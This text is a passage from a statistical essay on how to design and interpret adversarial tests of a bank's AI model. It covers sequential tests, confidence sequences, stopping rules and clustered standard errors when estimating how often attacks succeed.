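Many organisations choose a failure rate that is clearly unacceptable and one that is clearly good enough, and then limit the probability of making the wrong decision at each. This doesn't require them to estimate the loss from a mistake. Quality engineers call this method acceptance sampling. It corresponds to a simpler loss that Wald also proposes, which is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. Either decision counts as right when p is between the two chosen rates.

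Suppose the bank considers a rate of 1% unacceptable and a rate of 0.1% good. Under the rule "release after 0 successes in 300 trials", a system with p = 1% passes with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. Zero-failure bounds control this error. But the bank would also reject a good assistant (p = 0.1%) with probability 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or 25.9%.

Allowing a few successes reduces the number of good systems rejected, but it takes more trials to keep bad ones out.

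| Rule for release | Passes if p = 1% | Passes if p = 0.5% | Rejected if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 successes in 300 trials | 4.9% | 22% | 25.9% |
| At most 1 in 473 | 5.0% | 32% | 8.2% |
| At most 2 in 628 | 5.0% | 39% | 2.6% |

With 173 extra trials, the bank can cut wrongful rejections by two thirds. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a trial costs and how much the bank loses by withholding a good assistant. The middle column shows that more systems with p = 0.5%, which is between the two chosen rates, pass under the longer plans. The bank should want this if its break-even rate is 1%, but not if it chose 1% only as an outer limit.

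Adding trials can also make a plan worse. A test with no successes needs 299 trials to support the 1% limit, and the bank can't allow one success until it runs 473. Between those sizes, each extra trial only gives a good system another chance to fail. A system with p = 0.1% passes 74% of the time with 299 trials, 62% with 472, and 92% with 473.

Krishnamoorthy and Peng, in *Some Properties of the Exact and Score Methods for Binomial Proportion*, find the same oscillation and recommend searching upwards from a small n until both error rates are low enough. They also give an approximate formula based on the normal curve but warn that it can be unsatisfactory. If the bank wants to pass a 0.1% system at least 80% of the time, the formula gives 447 trials. With 447 trials, the rule must still reject after a single success, so a 0.1% system passes only 64% of the time. The smallest test that meets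 both requirements has 473 trials.

### What is another trial worth?

An acceptance plan takes the two error rates as given. If the bank can state a prior and put prices on the outcomes, it can calculate how many trials to run. Information has value here only if it might change the decision. The expected value of sample information is the expected gain from choosing after the test, minus the expected gain from choosing now. For a release decision where withholding earns nothing, it is:

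EVSI(n) = Σ P(x) × max(0, G(x)) − max(0, G₀)

Here G₀ is the expected gain from releasing without a test, G(x) is the expected gain from releasing after x successes in n trials, and P(x) is the probability of that result, averaged over the prior. The best n maximises EVSI(n) minus the cost of the trials.

Suppose that each trial costs £2, mostly to pay someone to read the reply. As before, release earns £10,000, the assistant faces 10,000 attacks, and each disclosure does £100 of harm. The bank thinks the repaired assistant fails against about 2% of attacks and gives this belief the weight of 50 trials, so its prior is Beta(1,49). If the bank released the assistant now, it would earn £10,000 but expect £20,000 of harm, a net loss of £10,000. Without a test the bank would therefore withhold the assistant, so the second term of the formula is zero.

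After n trials with x successes, the posterior mean is (1+x)/(50+n), and the bank should release if this is below 1%. The probabilities of seeing no successes and exactly one are:

P(0) = 49/(49+n)

P(1) = 49n/((49+n)(48+n))

A test of 50 trials has no value to the bank, because no result would give it a reason to release. Even if every attack fails, the posterior mean falls only to 1/100, which is exactly break-even. With 207 trials, the possible results are as follows.

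| Successes in 207 trials | Probability | Posterior mean | Decision | Expected gain | Probability × gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1% | 0.39% | Release | £6,109 | £1,169 |
| 1 | 15.5% | 0.78% | Release | £2,218 | £345 |
| 2 or more | 65.3% | 1.17% or more | Withhold | £0 | £0 |

The test is worth £1,514 and costs £414, a net gain of £1,100. Repeating the calculation for other values of n gives:

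| Trials | Release after at most | Value of the test | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | never | £0 | £100 | −£100 |
| 100 | 0 successes | £1,096 | £200 | £896 |
| 207 | 1 success | £1,514 | £414 | £1,100 |
| 300 | 2 successes | £1,671 | £600 | £1,071 |
| 1,000 | 9 successes | £1,957 | £2,000 | −£43 |

The net gain is highest at 207 trials, so the bank should run 207 and release if at most one attack succeeds. The exact number hardly matters, since 200 trials would be only about £2 worse. A test that revealed p exactly would be worth £2,100, so the bank should never pay more than that for testing.

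At these prices, requiring 95% confidence that p is below 1% would be expensive. The rule "release after 0 successes in 300" has a net gain of £403, about £700 less than the best plan, because it withholds the assistant after one or two successes, when releasing it would still be profitable on average.

Larger stakes justify more testing, but not in proportion. If both the benefit and the harm were a hundred times as large, the best test would have about 2,700 trials, thirteen times as many as with the original stakes. Once a test is fairly long, the expected loss from remaining uncertainty falls roughly as 1/n, so the best n grows roughly with the square root of the stakes. All these figures are for a bank that fixes n in advance. Wald points out that testing in stages can lower the expected cost, because the tester can stop early if the first results are clear.

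### Whose prior?

A critic might accept the arithmetic and reject the prior. Wald himself thought that in many problems there is no prior, or none that the experimenter knows. The answer to this calculation also changes a great deal with the prior:

| Prior | Mean | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1,1) | 50% | Withhold without testing |
| Beta(1,49) | 2% | 207 trials |
| Beta(1,199) | 0.5% | About 60 trials, then release unless two or more attacks succeed |

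Under the uniform prior, which seems neutral, the bank should not test at all. This prior gives only a 1% probability to rates below break-even, so even perfect information would be worth £50, and no test of fewer than 99 trials could change the decision. Under the third prior, the bank is already fairly confident that it should release, and the best test is worth only about £21 more than it costs.

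One reply is that priors are hard to avoid. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) proved that, under weak conditions, for any decision rule there is a Bayes rule (one that is optimal for some prior) that does at least as well at every p. A bank that refuses to state a prior therefore gains nothing by using a rule that isn't Bayes, and if it uses a Bayes rule, it acts as though it held a prior. Robbins noted, however, that there are usually so many Bayes rules that the statistician still has to choose among them.

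The theorem therefore doesn't determine which prior is right, but the bank can publish the calculation for several priors that its critics might hold. If all of them lead to the same decision, the disagreement over priors doesn't affect whether to release. If they lead to different decisions, as in the table, the case for release depends partly on the evidence for the prior, and the bank should be asked to provide it.

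### When harm has no agreed price

The figure of £100 per disclosure is also open to dispute, because it is hard to put a price on preventing a stalker from learning an address. Wald acknowledged that losses can be difficult to quantify, and suggested simply classifying decisions as right or wrong instead.

The bank often doesn't need an exact figure for the harm a disclosure causes. After 207 clean trials, the posterior mean is 1/257, and releasing the assistant is worthwhile if the average harm per disclosure is below £257. People who disagree about whether the harm is £50 or £200 can still agree to release. Anyone who thinks it is £1,000 would disagree with them, and more attack prompts won't settle that disagreement because it is about the value of privacy.

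The objection is harder to answer when one kind of mistake kills people and the other loses money. Wald suggests first limiting the probability of the more serious error, then minimising the remaining risk within that limit, much as an acceptance plan does. The limit still implies a price for the more serious error, even though nobody has to state it. With the Beta(1,49) prior and a fixed test of 300 trials, the rule "release only after 0 successes" is the best choice for a bank that values the harm of a disclosure at between £175 and £350. At a lower price, the bank should also release after one success, and at a higher price it should withhold even after none. Setting an error rate of 5% by convention still involves a value judgement, but makes it harder for others to see and challenge.

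Catastrophic harm is harder to account for because the average harm may depend on events that never occur in the test. Suppose that one disclosure in 10,000 leads to a loss of £5 million. This adds £500 to the average harm, raising it from £100 to £600 and lowering the break-even rate from 1% to 0.17%. The bank would now need more than 550 clean trials before it could release. Yet it would expect to see only a handful of disclosures in any test it could afford, and it could not tell from those transcripts whether the severe cases are one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. At one in 1,000, the average harm would be £5,100 and the break-even rate about 0.02%. The test measures how often the assistant fails, so the bank needs another source for its estimate of the worst consequences.

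## Does it matter when the tester stops?

So far, the bank has fixed the number of trials before each test. Many adversarial testers instead keep attacking until an attack succeeds. If the first success comes on trial N, they might report an attack success rate of 1/N, which on average makes the system look much less safe than it is.

### Stopping at the first success

The first success comes on trial n if n−1 attacks fail and the next one succeeds, so N follows the geometric distribution:

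P(N = n) = (1−p)^(n−1) p

The average of N is 1/p, or 100 trials if p is 1%. But the average of 1/N is not p. To find it, we weight each possible report by its probability and use the series q + q²/2 + q³/3 + … = ln(1/(1−q)), with q = 1−p:

E[1/N] = Σ (1/n)(1−p)^(n−1) p = p ln(1/p)/(1−p)

At p = 1%, the average report is 4.65%, more than four and a half times the true rate. At p = 0.1%, it is nearly seven times the true rate. Early successes cause the bias. When p = 1%, the first attack works in one test in a hundred and the tester reports 100%, which alone adds one percentage point to the average. Unusually long tests cannot offset this, because no report can fall below zero.

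Haldane's remedy, in *On a method of estimating frequencies* (1945), is to continue testing until there are r successes, with r at least 2, and estimate p by (r−1)/(N−1), where N is the number of trials. Statisticians call this inverse sampling, because the tester fixes the number of successes and leaves the number of trials to chance. *Inverse Statistical Variates* (1945) reports that Haldane had described it as a way of counting blood cells under a microscope.

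To see why the estimate is unbiased, note that the last trial is always a success and the other r−1 successes can fall anywhere among the first n−1 trials:

P(N = n) = C(n−1, r−1) p^r (1−p)^(n−r)

Multiplying C(n−1, r−1) by (r−1)/(n−1) gives C(n−2, r−2), so the average of the estimate is:

p × Σ C(n−2, r−2) p^(r−1) (1−p)^(n−r)

Each term of the sum is the probability that the (r−1)th success comes on trial n−1. These probabilities add up to 1, so only the factor p remains. In effect, Haldane discards the last trial, which is always a success under the stopping rule, and takes the success rate in the rest. When r = 1, no successes remain. The only unbiased estimate is then 100% if the first attack works and 0% otherwise, which is useless.

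Inverse sampling also controls the relative error. For small p, the standard error is about 1/√(r−2) of the true rate, whatever that rate is, so stopping after ten successes gives a relative error of about 35%. No fixed number of trials can do this for every p. *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (2024) makes the same point about estimating the odds p/(1−p). But the tester can't predict how long the test will take. Ten successes take 1,000 trials on average at p = 1% and 10,000 at p = 0.1%, and the test never ends if no attack can succeed.

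In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) use the waiting time itself as a safety measure, defined as the number of replies a model must generate for a given prompt before one is unsafe. They calculate a lower bound on this number, because many prompts produce no unsafe reply in any practical number of tries. Their methods come from survival analysis, which deals with waiting times that may outlast the period of observation.

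### The same data from two designs

Suppose the bank's records show 100 attacks, of which only the last succeeded. The tester may have planned 100 trials or planned to stop at the first success. The replies are the same either way, but the exact 95% intervals differ.

| | 100 trials planned | Stop at the first success |
|---|---|---|
| Exact 95% interval | 0.03% to 5.45% | 0.03% to 3.66% |
| 95% credible interval, uniform prior | 0.24% to 5.39% | 0.24% to 5.39% |

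The upper limits differ because the plan determines which results count as at least this good for the system. If the tester planned 100 trials, those results are zero or one success. If the tester planned to stop at the first success, they are any in which the first 99 attacks fail. At p = 4%, the probability of such results is 8.7% under the first plan and 1.8% under the second. Only 1.8% is below the 2.5% threshold, so the bank can rule out 4% only if the tester planned to stop at the first success.

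Both plans give the same credible interval because the likelihood, the probability of the observed data as a function of p, has the same shape for each. It is 100p(1−p)^99 for the first plan and p(1−p)^99 for the second. The factor of 100 does not depend on p, so it cancels when we calculate the posterior. According to the likelihood principle, proportional likelihoods carry the same evidence about p, so the two plans should lead to the same conclusion. Confidence intervals violate this principle because their coverage depends on results that the test could have produced but did not.

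Lindley and Phillips (1976), in *Inference for a Bernoulli process (a Bayesian view)*, provided the standard example, which *The likelihood principle* works through. A coin lands heads nine times and tails three times. If the experimenter planned 12 tosses, the probability of at least nine heads from a fair coin is 7.3%. If the experimenter planned to stop at the third tail, the probability is 3.3%. At the usual 5% threshold, the experimenter can declare the coin biased only under the second plan, although the tosses are the same.

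Leonard Savage, a leading Bayesian, objected that the plan for when to stop exists only in the experimenter's head and should not affect what the data show. Allan Birnbaum strengthened the case in 1962 by deriving the likelihood principle from two premises that many of its opponents accept. One is that a summary that keeps all the information about p supports the same conclusions as the full data. The other is that if a coin toss decides which of two experiments to run, only the one that was run matters.

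The main frequentist reply is that the stopping rule is part of the test, whatever the experimenter was thinking. *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013) argues that the rule changes the test's error probabilities and therefore its capacity to expose a false claim. In a 1962 debate with Savage, reproduced as *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (2021), Peter Armitage agreed that posterior probabilities do not depend on the stopping rule. Savage took this as a point in favour of Bayesian methods, but Armitage wrote, "My own feeling goes the other way." He worried about investigators who deliberately stop once the data have moved far enough from a hypothesis. George Barnard suggested in 1947 that stopping rules were irrelevant, but later limited this to "certain circumstances" (*Barnard's Birthday*, 2013).

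A Bayesian must also use the same prior for both plans. *The likelihood principle and reference priors* points out that the prior given by Jeffreys' rule depends on the experiment. The rule gives Beta(1/2, 1/2) for a fixed number of trials and a prior with more weight near zero for inverse sampling. The upper limits for the bank's 100 attacks are then about 4.6% and 3.6%, so an analyst who follows this rule also violates the likelihood principle.

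In this example, ignoring the stopping rule does little harm. A tester who stops at the first success but uses the interval for 100 planned trials gets the same lower limit and a higher upper limit, which overstates the risk. Stopping when the system looks safe is more dangerous.

### Repeated looks at the data

Each acceptance plan in the previous section passed a 1% system about 5% of the time. Suppose the bank tries three such plans in turn. It releases the assistant if the first 299 trials are clean. If they aren't, it continues to 473 trials in total and allows one success, and then if necessary to 628 and allows two. A 1% system then has a 9.3% chance of passing at one of the three looks, nearly twice its chance under any single plan. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes the same problem in automated driving, where each extension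 of the test gives an inadequate system another chance to pass by luck.

If the bank kept testing for as long as it took, a system with a true rate of 1% would be certain to pass eventually. The observed rate keeps fluctuating around 1%, and at some point it falls far enough below for the exact bound to drop under 1%. That might take an enormous number of tests, but the bank could still report a 95% bound that looked valid.

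*Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) measures how repeated checking affects leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on a shared set of questions. They simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 questions and recalculated the usual 95% intervals for the models' ranks at 200 points along the way. At least one interval was wrong in 30% of runs with one standard test and in 51% with another. With a single planned check, the figures were 3.3% and 3.6%, so repeated checking caused most of the errors.

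A Bayesian can answer that posterior probabilities remain correct on average over the prior. If p comes from the prior, then p is below 1% in 95% of the tests that end with a 95% posterior probability that it is, whatever the stopping rule. But this guarantee doesn't hold for each value of p. With a uniform prior, a system whose rate is exactly 1% would eventually pass. A developer who relies on the Bayesian answer therefore has to convince others of the prior, and should still disclose the stopping rule for those who reject that prior.

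### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Wald showed in the 1940s how to check the results after every trial while still controlling the error rates. His test chooses between two values of p, here a good rate of 0.1% and a bad rate of 1%. After each trial the bank updates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far at the bad rate divided by their probability at the good rate. The ratio starts at 1. Each successful attack multiplies it by 0.01/0.001 = 10, and each failed attack multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991.

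The bank rejects the assistant if the ratio reaches an upper boundary and releases it if the ratio reaches a lower one. With α for the permitted chance of rejecting a good system and β for that of passing a bad one, Wald's boundaries are:

upper = (1−β)/α

lower = β/(1−α)

If both error probabilities are 5%, the boundaries are 19 and 1/19. Any sequence of results that reaches the upper boundary is at least 19 times as probable at the bad rate as at the good one, so the probability of rejecting a good system is at most a nineteenth of the probability of rejecting a bad one.

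The assistant passes after 326 trials with no successes. One success delays the pass to trial 581, and each further success delays it by roughly another 255 trials. Two successes within the first 185 trials lead to rejection. The table compares this test with a fixed plan that releases the assistant if there are at most two successes in 628 trials.

| True rate | Passes the fixed plan | Passes the sequential test | Average trials in the sequential test |
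|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97.4% | 97.7% | 415 |
| 0.4% | 54% | 54% | about 530 |
| 1% | 5.0% | 5.1% | 247 |

The sequential test makes almost the same decisions with a third fewer trials for the good system and 61% fewer for the bad one. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) recounts Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz's proof that no test with error probabilities as low needs fewer trials on average at either of the two rates. The proof does not cover rates in between. At a rate of 0.4%, about a quarter of the sequential tests run past 628 trials, which is awkward for a tester with a fixed budget.

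The error rates differ from the planned 5% because the ratio usually overshoots the upper boundary. One successful attack multiplies the ratio by ten, so it may jump from 5 to 50. As a result, the bank rejects only 2.3% of good systems. The ratio barely overshoots the lower boundary, since each failed attack reduces it by less than 1%.

When the test compares only two rates, the Bayesian and frequentist answers are nearly the same. If the bank starts with even odds between the two rates, a likelihood ratio of 1/19 gives a 95% posterior probability for the good rate. A Bayesian who stops at 95% certainty in either direction is running Wald's test, and passes about 5% of bad systems.

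*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses Wald's test to detect whether a change to an AI agent's prompt, tools or model has made the agent worse. A conventional test that can detect a drop of ten percentage points needs about 100 runs per scenario. In experiments with five models, three scenarios and 7,605 runs in total, Wald's test cut the number of runs by 78%, though the paper elsewhere gives an expected reduction of about 50%. The reduction can be larger when an agent performs clearly better or worse than the two rates under test, so neither figure will apply to every evaluation.

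### Confidence sequences

Wald's test decides between two rates, but a tester may want an interval that is valid whenever testing stops. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each trial, with at least a 95% probability that *all* of them contain p. The tester can stop for any reason, including a promising result or a spent budget, and report the latest interval.

The guarantee comes from an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. A gambler who starts with £1, makes only fair or unfavourable bets and never goes into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20. If the gambler stops on reaching £20, the average capital at the end is at most £1. That average is also at least £20 times the probability of reaching £20, so the probability can't exceed 5%. The gambler's capital is a nonnegative supermartingale, a process whose expected next value is never above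 its current one.

To build the sequence, we let gamblers bet against each candidate value of p. A gambler who believes the rate is q multiplies the stake by q/p when an attack succeeds and by (1−q)/(1−p) when it fails. If p is the true rate, the average multiplier is:

p × q/p + (1−p) × (1−q)/(1−p) = 1

If p is right, the bets are fair and the capital will probably never reach £20. If p is wrong, the capital of a gambler who backs a value nearer the truth will tend to grow. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) explain in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* that the confidence sequence consists of all the candidate values of p against which the capital has not reached £20. The capital of a single gambler is the likelihood ratio from Wald's test. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) uses this ratio to monitor a robot's estimates of its own position,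 with an alarm when evidence of overconfidence passes the threshold.

No single q suits every test, so we divide the initial £1 equally among gamblers who back every value between 0 and 1. Their combined capital after x successes in n trials works out at 1/((n+1) × P(X = x | p)). We therefore keep every p for which:

P(X = x | p) > 0.05/(n+1)

For the bank's original 2 successes in 200 trials, this gives 0.01% to 6.18%, compared with 0.12% to 3.57% for the exact interval. The freedom to stop at any time makes the interval about 1.8 times as long, and the ratio grows slowly as the test continues. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which concerns experiments on the internal workings of models, uses a simpler method. It divides the 5% chance of error among all possible values of n and uses bounds designed for the worst case, p = 50%. After 200 trials, its interval extends 19.2 percentage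 points either way, twice the 9.6 points that the corresponding bound gives when n is fixed in advance.

The number of extra trials also depends on how the gamblers bet. With capital spread equally over all rates, the tester would need 984 clean trials to claim that p is below 1%, instead of 299, because most of the capital goes to gamblers who back high rates and lose almost everything as attacks fail. If half the capital instead backs a rate of exactly zero, about 370 clean trials are enough. The first successful attack wipes out that half, but the gamblers holding the other half can keep betting. The tester must choose the split before the test, much as a Bayesian chooses a prior, but a poor choice only lengthens the interval and does not affect its coverage.

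### Early stopping in model evaluation

Khosravi and Huo extend this betting method to the ranks of many models at once. In the simulation with 200 looks, their method was wrong in 1.6% of runs. They also replayed the results of 395 language models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and stopped testing each model once it was clear whether it belonged in the top three. This took 6.2% of the full evaluation, mainly because most of the models were far from the top. For the 20 best models alone, it took 31%. The guarantee requires the questions to come in random order, since an early run of easy ones could skew the bets.

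Hsu and Shekhar tried to reduce testing further by using earlier models' results to predict which questions would be most informative about a new model. Their intervals remain valid even if the predictions are poor, but on some datasets, picking questions uniformly at random did better.

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) presents AISI's Bayesian approach, a program that ends an evaluation once the 97% credible interval is narrower than a chosen width. He cites the likelihood argument and Barnard's 1947 paper to justify ignoring the stopping rule in the analysis. He tested the program in nine settings, mostly with 200 questions asked ten times each and a target width of five percentage points. He ran every trial and then checked where the program would have stopped. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials and changed the score by an average of 0.6 percentage points.

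We can learn little about rare failures from these results, because the lowest success rate in the nine settings was about 5%. A width of five points is also too coarse for a system that fails 1% of the time. With a uniform prior, 68 trials without a failure would be enough to reach that width. Pilditch recognises the problem, and when the estimated rate is below 1%, the program multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. That would raise the number of trials needed from 68 to 348.

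In a simulation with moderately varied questions, Pilditch's nominal 94% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time. He attributes this to small samples and stresses that the program guarantees an interval's width, not its coverage. That may be acceptable for deciding where to run more trials, but a safety claim needs a bound with known coverage. The bank could use such a program during development and then support its claim with a separate test that uses a fixed n or a confidence sequence.

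*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses a confidence sequence to decide when a system can be released. The sequence gives an upper bound on the probability that the next input will produce an unsafe behaviour that testing has not yet revealed, and testing stops once that bound falls below a chosen threshold. The method limits the chance of stopping too early, and the test will eventually end if the system has a countable set of possible outputs, as a text generator does. But the bound holds only for the distribution of inputs used in the test.

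## What if the trials are not independent or not alike?

The bank's tester sent 200 different prompts once each. Many tests of language models instead use fewer prompts and send each one many times, because the replies vary and repeats are easy to set up. Suppose the tester had drawn 20 prompts from the pool and sent each one 50 times, and that two succeeded 41 times each while the other 18 never did. That makes 82 successes in 1,000 trials, or 8.2%, with an exact 95% interval of 6.6% to 10.1%.

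This interval is far too narrow. Drawing one vulnerable prompt instead of two would have given a rate of about 4%, and drawing three would have given about 12%. Both rates lie outside the interval, though neither draw would have been surprising.

### What repeats are worth

Let p_i be the success rate of prompt i, and let p be the average over the whole pool. A trial on a randomly drawn prompt has variance p(1−p), as before. Two trials on the same prompt share the same p_i, so their covariance is Var(p_i), the variance of the success rates between prompts. Dividing this by p(1−p) gives the within-prompt correlation:

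ρ = Var(p_i) / (p(1−p))

It is 0 if every prompt has the same success rate, and 1 if every prompt works either always or never.

With m attempts per prompt, the variance of one prompt's count of successes contains m variances and m(m−1) covariances:

m p(1−p) + m(m−1) ρ p(1−p) = m p(1−p) × [1 + (m−1)ρ]

The tester drew the prompts independently, so their variances add up. The variance of the overall rate is therefore the usual p(1−p)/n multiplied by a factor called the design effect:

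design effect = 1 + (m−1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of trials divided by the design effect. The bank's results imply a ρ of about 0.8, so the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.8 = 40.2, and the 1,000 trials are equivalent to about 25 independent ones. Sending each prompt once would have given 20 independent trials, so the other 980 added the equivalent of about five.

| Attempts at each of 20 prompts | Total trials | Effective sample size if ρ = 0.1 | Effective sample size if ρ = 0.8 |
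|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 100 | 71 | 23.8 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 169 | 24.9 |
| Unlimited | – | 200 | 25 |

The effective sample size cannot exceed the number of prompts divided by ρ, no matter how many times the tester repeats each prompt. A tester who can run 1,000 trials and wants to estimate p should therefore send 1,000 different prompts once each, if the pool is large enough.

### When repeats do no harm

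Sometimes the claim concerns only the prompts in the test. Suppose the 20 prompts are attacks that customers have already reported, and the bank wants to know how often they still work. Then the prompts are fixed and only the replies are random. The variance of the overall rate is the average of p_i(1−p_i), divided by n. This is at most p(1−p)/n, so the ordinary binomial formula never understates the variance.

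In the example, the standard error for this claim is 0.38 percentage points, less than half the 0.87 points from the binomial formula. For a claim about the whole pool, the standard error is 5.5 points. All three calculations use the same data, so a report that gives an interval should specify whether the interval is for these prompts or for others like them.

### Clustered standard errors

Social scientists have long used clustered standard errors for data that come in related groups. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the paper behind Anthropic's advice on the central limit theorem, recommended them for language-model tests. For each trial, we take the outcome (1 or 0) minus the overall rate. We add up these differences within each prompt, square each prompt's total, add the squares, take the square root and divide by n:

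SE = √(Σ over prompts of (successes − m p̂)²) / n

At the overall rate of 8.2%, each prompt would have 4.1 successes. The two vulnerable prompts each have 36.9 more than that, and the other 18 each have 4.1 fewer. The squares of these differences add up to about 3,026, so the standard error is √3026/1000, or 5.5 percentage points.

If the outcomes within a group are unrelated, the clustered formula gives roughly the ordinary standard error, and if they are always the same, each group counts as a single observation. Real tests fall in between. Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three published tests. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The design effect is the square of this ratio, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was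 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, and only 1.10 on the third test.

For repeated attempts, Miller recommends averaging the outcomes for each prompt, then calculating the standard error across those averages. He warns against lowering the model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its replies are, just to reduce noise. If the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, making the model always give its most likely reply turns every rate into 0 or 1. The variance between prompts then rises from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated attempts cannot reduce it.

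The method has since become easier to apply with *evalci* (2026), a software library that calculates clustered standard errors directly from tables of test results. It describes all its statistical routines as decades old. It cites Miller's threefold difference as an effect of repeating the same item, but the figure came from different questions about the same passage.

Papers still differ in how they treat trials that may not be independent. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) replays the same 20 attack scenarios on five models and calculates Wilson intervals from the 100 pooled trials. It acknowledges that these trials are not fully independent, so it repeats its main comparison with the scenario as the unit of analysis. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) study how much attack success rates vary between runs. They test 1,000 prompts with five random seeds each and count these as 5,000 trials when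 calculating Wilson intervals.

At an observed rate of 50%, a Wilson interval for 5,000 trials runs from 48.6% to 51.4%. This interval doesn't account for the correlation between the five runs of each prompt. If ρ were 0.8, the design effect would be 4.2 and the interval would run from about 47.2% to 52.8%. Even if all five runs always agreed, there would still be 1,000 independent prompts, and the interval would be only √5 (about 2.2) times as wide. For a claim about those 1,000 prompts alone, the published interval is wide enough. The bank's error is much worse because it ran only 20 prompts, 50 times each.

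A tester who uses clustered standard errors also has to choose the right groups. If the 20 prompts were rewordings of four tricks, each trick should be treated as a group, and the bank would have only four groups, too few to estimate variation reliably. *Cortex* (2026), a report on software for coding agents, notes that resampling a single group gives an interval of zero length, which does not mean the estimate is certain.

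### The effective sample size in an exact interval

The clustered standard error does not cure the faults of the Wald interval. For the bank, going 1.96 standard errors either side of 8.2% gives −2.6% to 19.0%. Edward Korn and Barry Graubard proposed a better method for survey data in 1998, which Liu and Kott also describe. It first calculates the effective sample size from the estimated variance of the rate, v(p̂):

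n* = p̂(1−p̂) / v(p̂)

It then replaces n with n* and the number of successes with n*p̂ in the Clopper–Pearson interval, whose beta quantiles do not require whole numbers. For the bank, n* is 0.0753/0.00303, or 24.9, with 2.04 effective successes. The resulting interval is 1.0% to 26.4%, much like the interval for 2 successes in 25 independent trials. Its 95% coverage is no longer guaranteed, because n* is an estimate, and in this example it depends heavily on two prompts.

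The formula for n* fails when no attack succeeds, because the estimated variance is then zero. Korn and Graubard set n* equal to n in that case, and Liu and Kott do the same. After 1,000 clean trials, this would give the bank an upper bound of 0.3%, as if all the trials had been independent. But a clean test contains no information about ρ. If ρ were 0.8, the effective sample size would be 25 and the upper bound 11.3%.

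The bank can avoid guessing ρ by counting prompts instead of attempts. None of the 20 prompts succeeded in 50 attempts, so the exact upper bound on the share of prompts that succeed at least once in 50 attempts is 13.9%. A prompt's chance of succeeding in one attempt can't exceed its chance of succeeding at least once in 50, so 13.9% is also a valid upper bound on p. Without further assumptions the bank can't get a tighter bound, because each prompt might succeed either every time or never, in which case repeating it adds no information.

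### Different kinds of attack

Trials can differ without reducing precision. Suppose the bank expects 90% of real attacks to be simple and 10% to be elaborate. It sends 100 different prompts of each kind, and 1 simple and 20 elaborate attacks succeed. The pooled rate of 21/200, or 10.5%, is misleading because elaborate attacks made up half of the test but are expected to make up only a tenth of real attacks. Weighting each kind's success rate by its expected share gives 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%.

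The variance of this weighted rate is the sum of each kind's variance multiplied by the square of its weight. The standard error is 0.99 percentage points, and n* is about 290. The 200 trials give a more precise estimate than 200 drawn at random from real attacks would, because the tester fixed the mix of simple and elaborate attacks instead of leaving it to chance. The calculation depends on the accuracy of the 90% and 10% weights, which have to come from outside the test.

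### The beta-binomial model

The clustered standard error measures how much the success rates vary in total, but it can't tell us how many prompts are nearly harmless and how many nearly always work. For that, we need a model of how the rates are distributed. The usual choice is the beta distribution, which here describes actual differences between prompts instead of someone's beliefs. If p_i follows Beta(a,b), the number of successes in m attempts at one prompt has the beta-binomial distribution:

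P(X = x) = C(m,x) × B(a+x, b+m−x) / B(a,b)

B(a,b) is the beta function, the integral of p^(a−1) (1−p)^(b−1) from 0 to 1. The average rate is a/(a+b), and its variance between prompts is p(1−p)/(a+b+1), so:

ρ = 1/(a+b+1)

For the bank, a ρ of 0.8 means that a+b is 0.25, and an average of 8.2% then makes a about 0.02 and b about 0.23. Because both are below 1, most prompts have rates close to 0 or 1, as the results suggest. Software can estimate a and b by finding the values that make the observed counts most probable, even if some prompts received more attempts than others. The method assumes a shape for the distribution. It doesn't help after a clean test, because the data fit best when a shrinks towards zero.

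### Success within several attempts

A thief who fails can try again, so the bank may need the repeated-attempt success rate, which is the probability that at least one of k attempts on the same target succeeds. The bank should use this rate if it counts thieves who each try up to k times. If it counts separate attacks, it needs the single-attempt rate.

If the attempts are independent, a prompt with success rate p_i succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1−p_i)^k. It is tempting to put the average rate p̄ into this formula, but the result is too high unless all prompts have the same rate. As a function of p, (1−p)^k curves upwards for any k above 1. Jensen's inequality states that the average of such a function is at least its value at the average:

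average of (1−p_i)^k ≥ (1−p̄)^k

Subtracting both sides from 1 reverses the inequality, so 1 − (1−p̄)^k is at least as high as the true repeated-attempt success rate.

The error can be large. Suppose 10% of prompts succeed half the time and the rest never do, so the average success rate is 5%. For ten attempts, the formula gives a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, chance of at least one success. The true figure is about 10%, because almost all the vulnerable prompts succeed within ten attempts. At 100 attempts, the formula gives 99%, but the true figure is still about 10%.

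Assuming that all prompts are alike overstates the risk when a reader extrapolates from one attempt to many, but understates it when they work backwards from many attempts to one. A reader who sees a rate of 10% within ten attempts would infer a single-attempt rate of 1.05%, about a fifth of the true 5%.

If the tester has made at least k attempts at each prompt, no model is needed. *Cortex* uses an estimator from research on code generation. For a prompt with c successes in n attempts, it calculates the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain at least one success:

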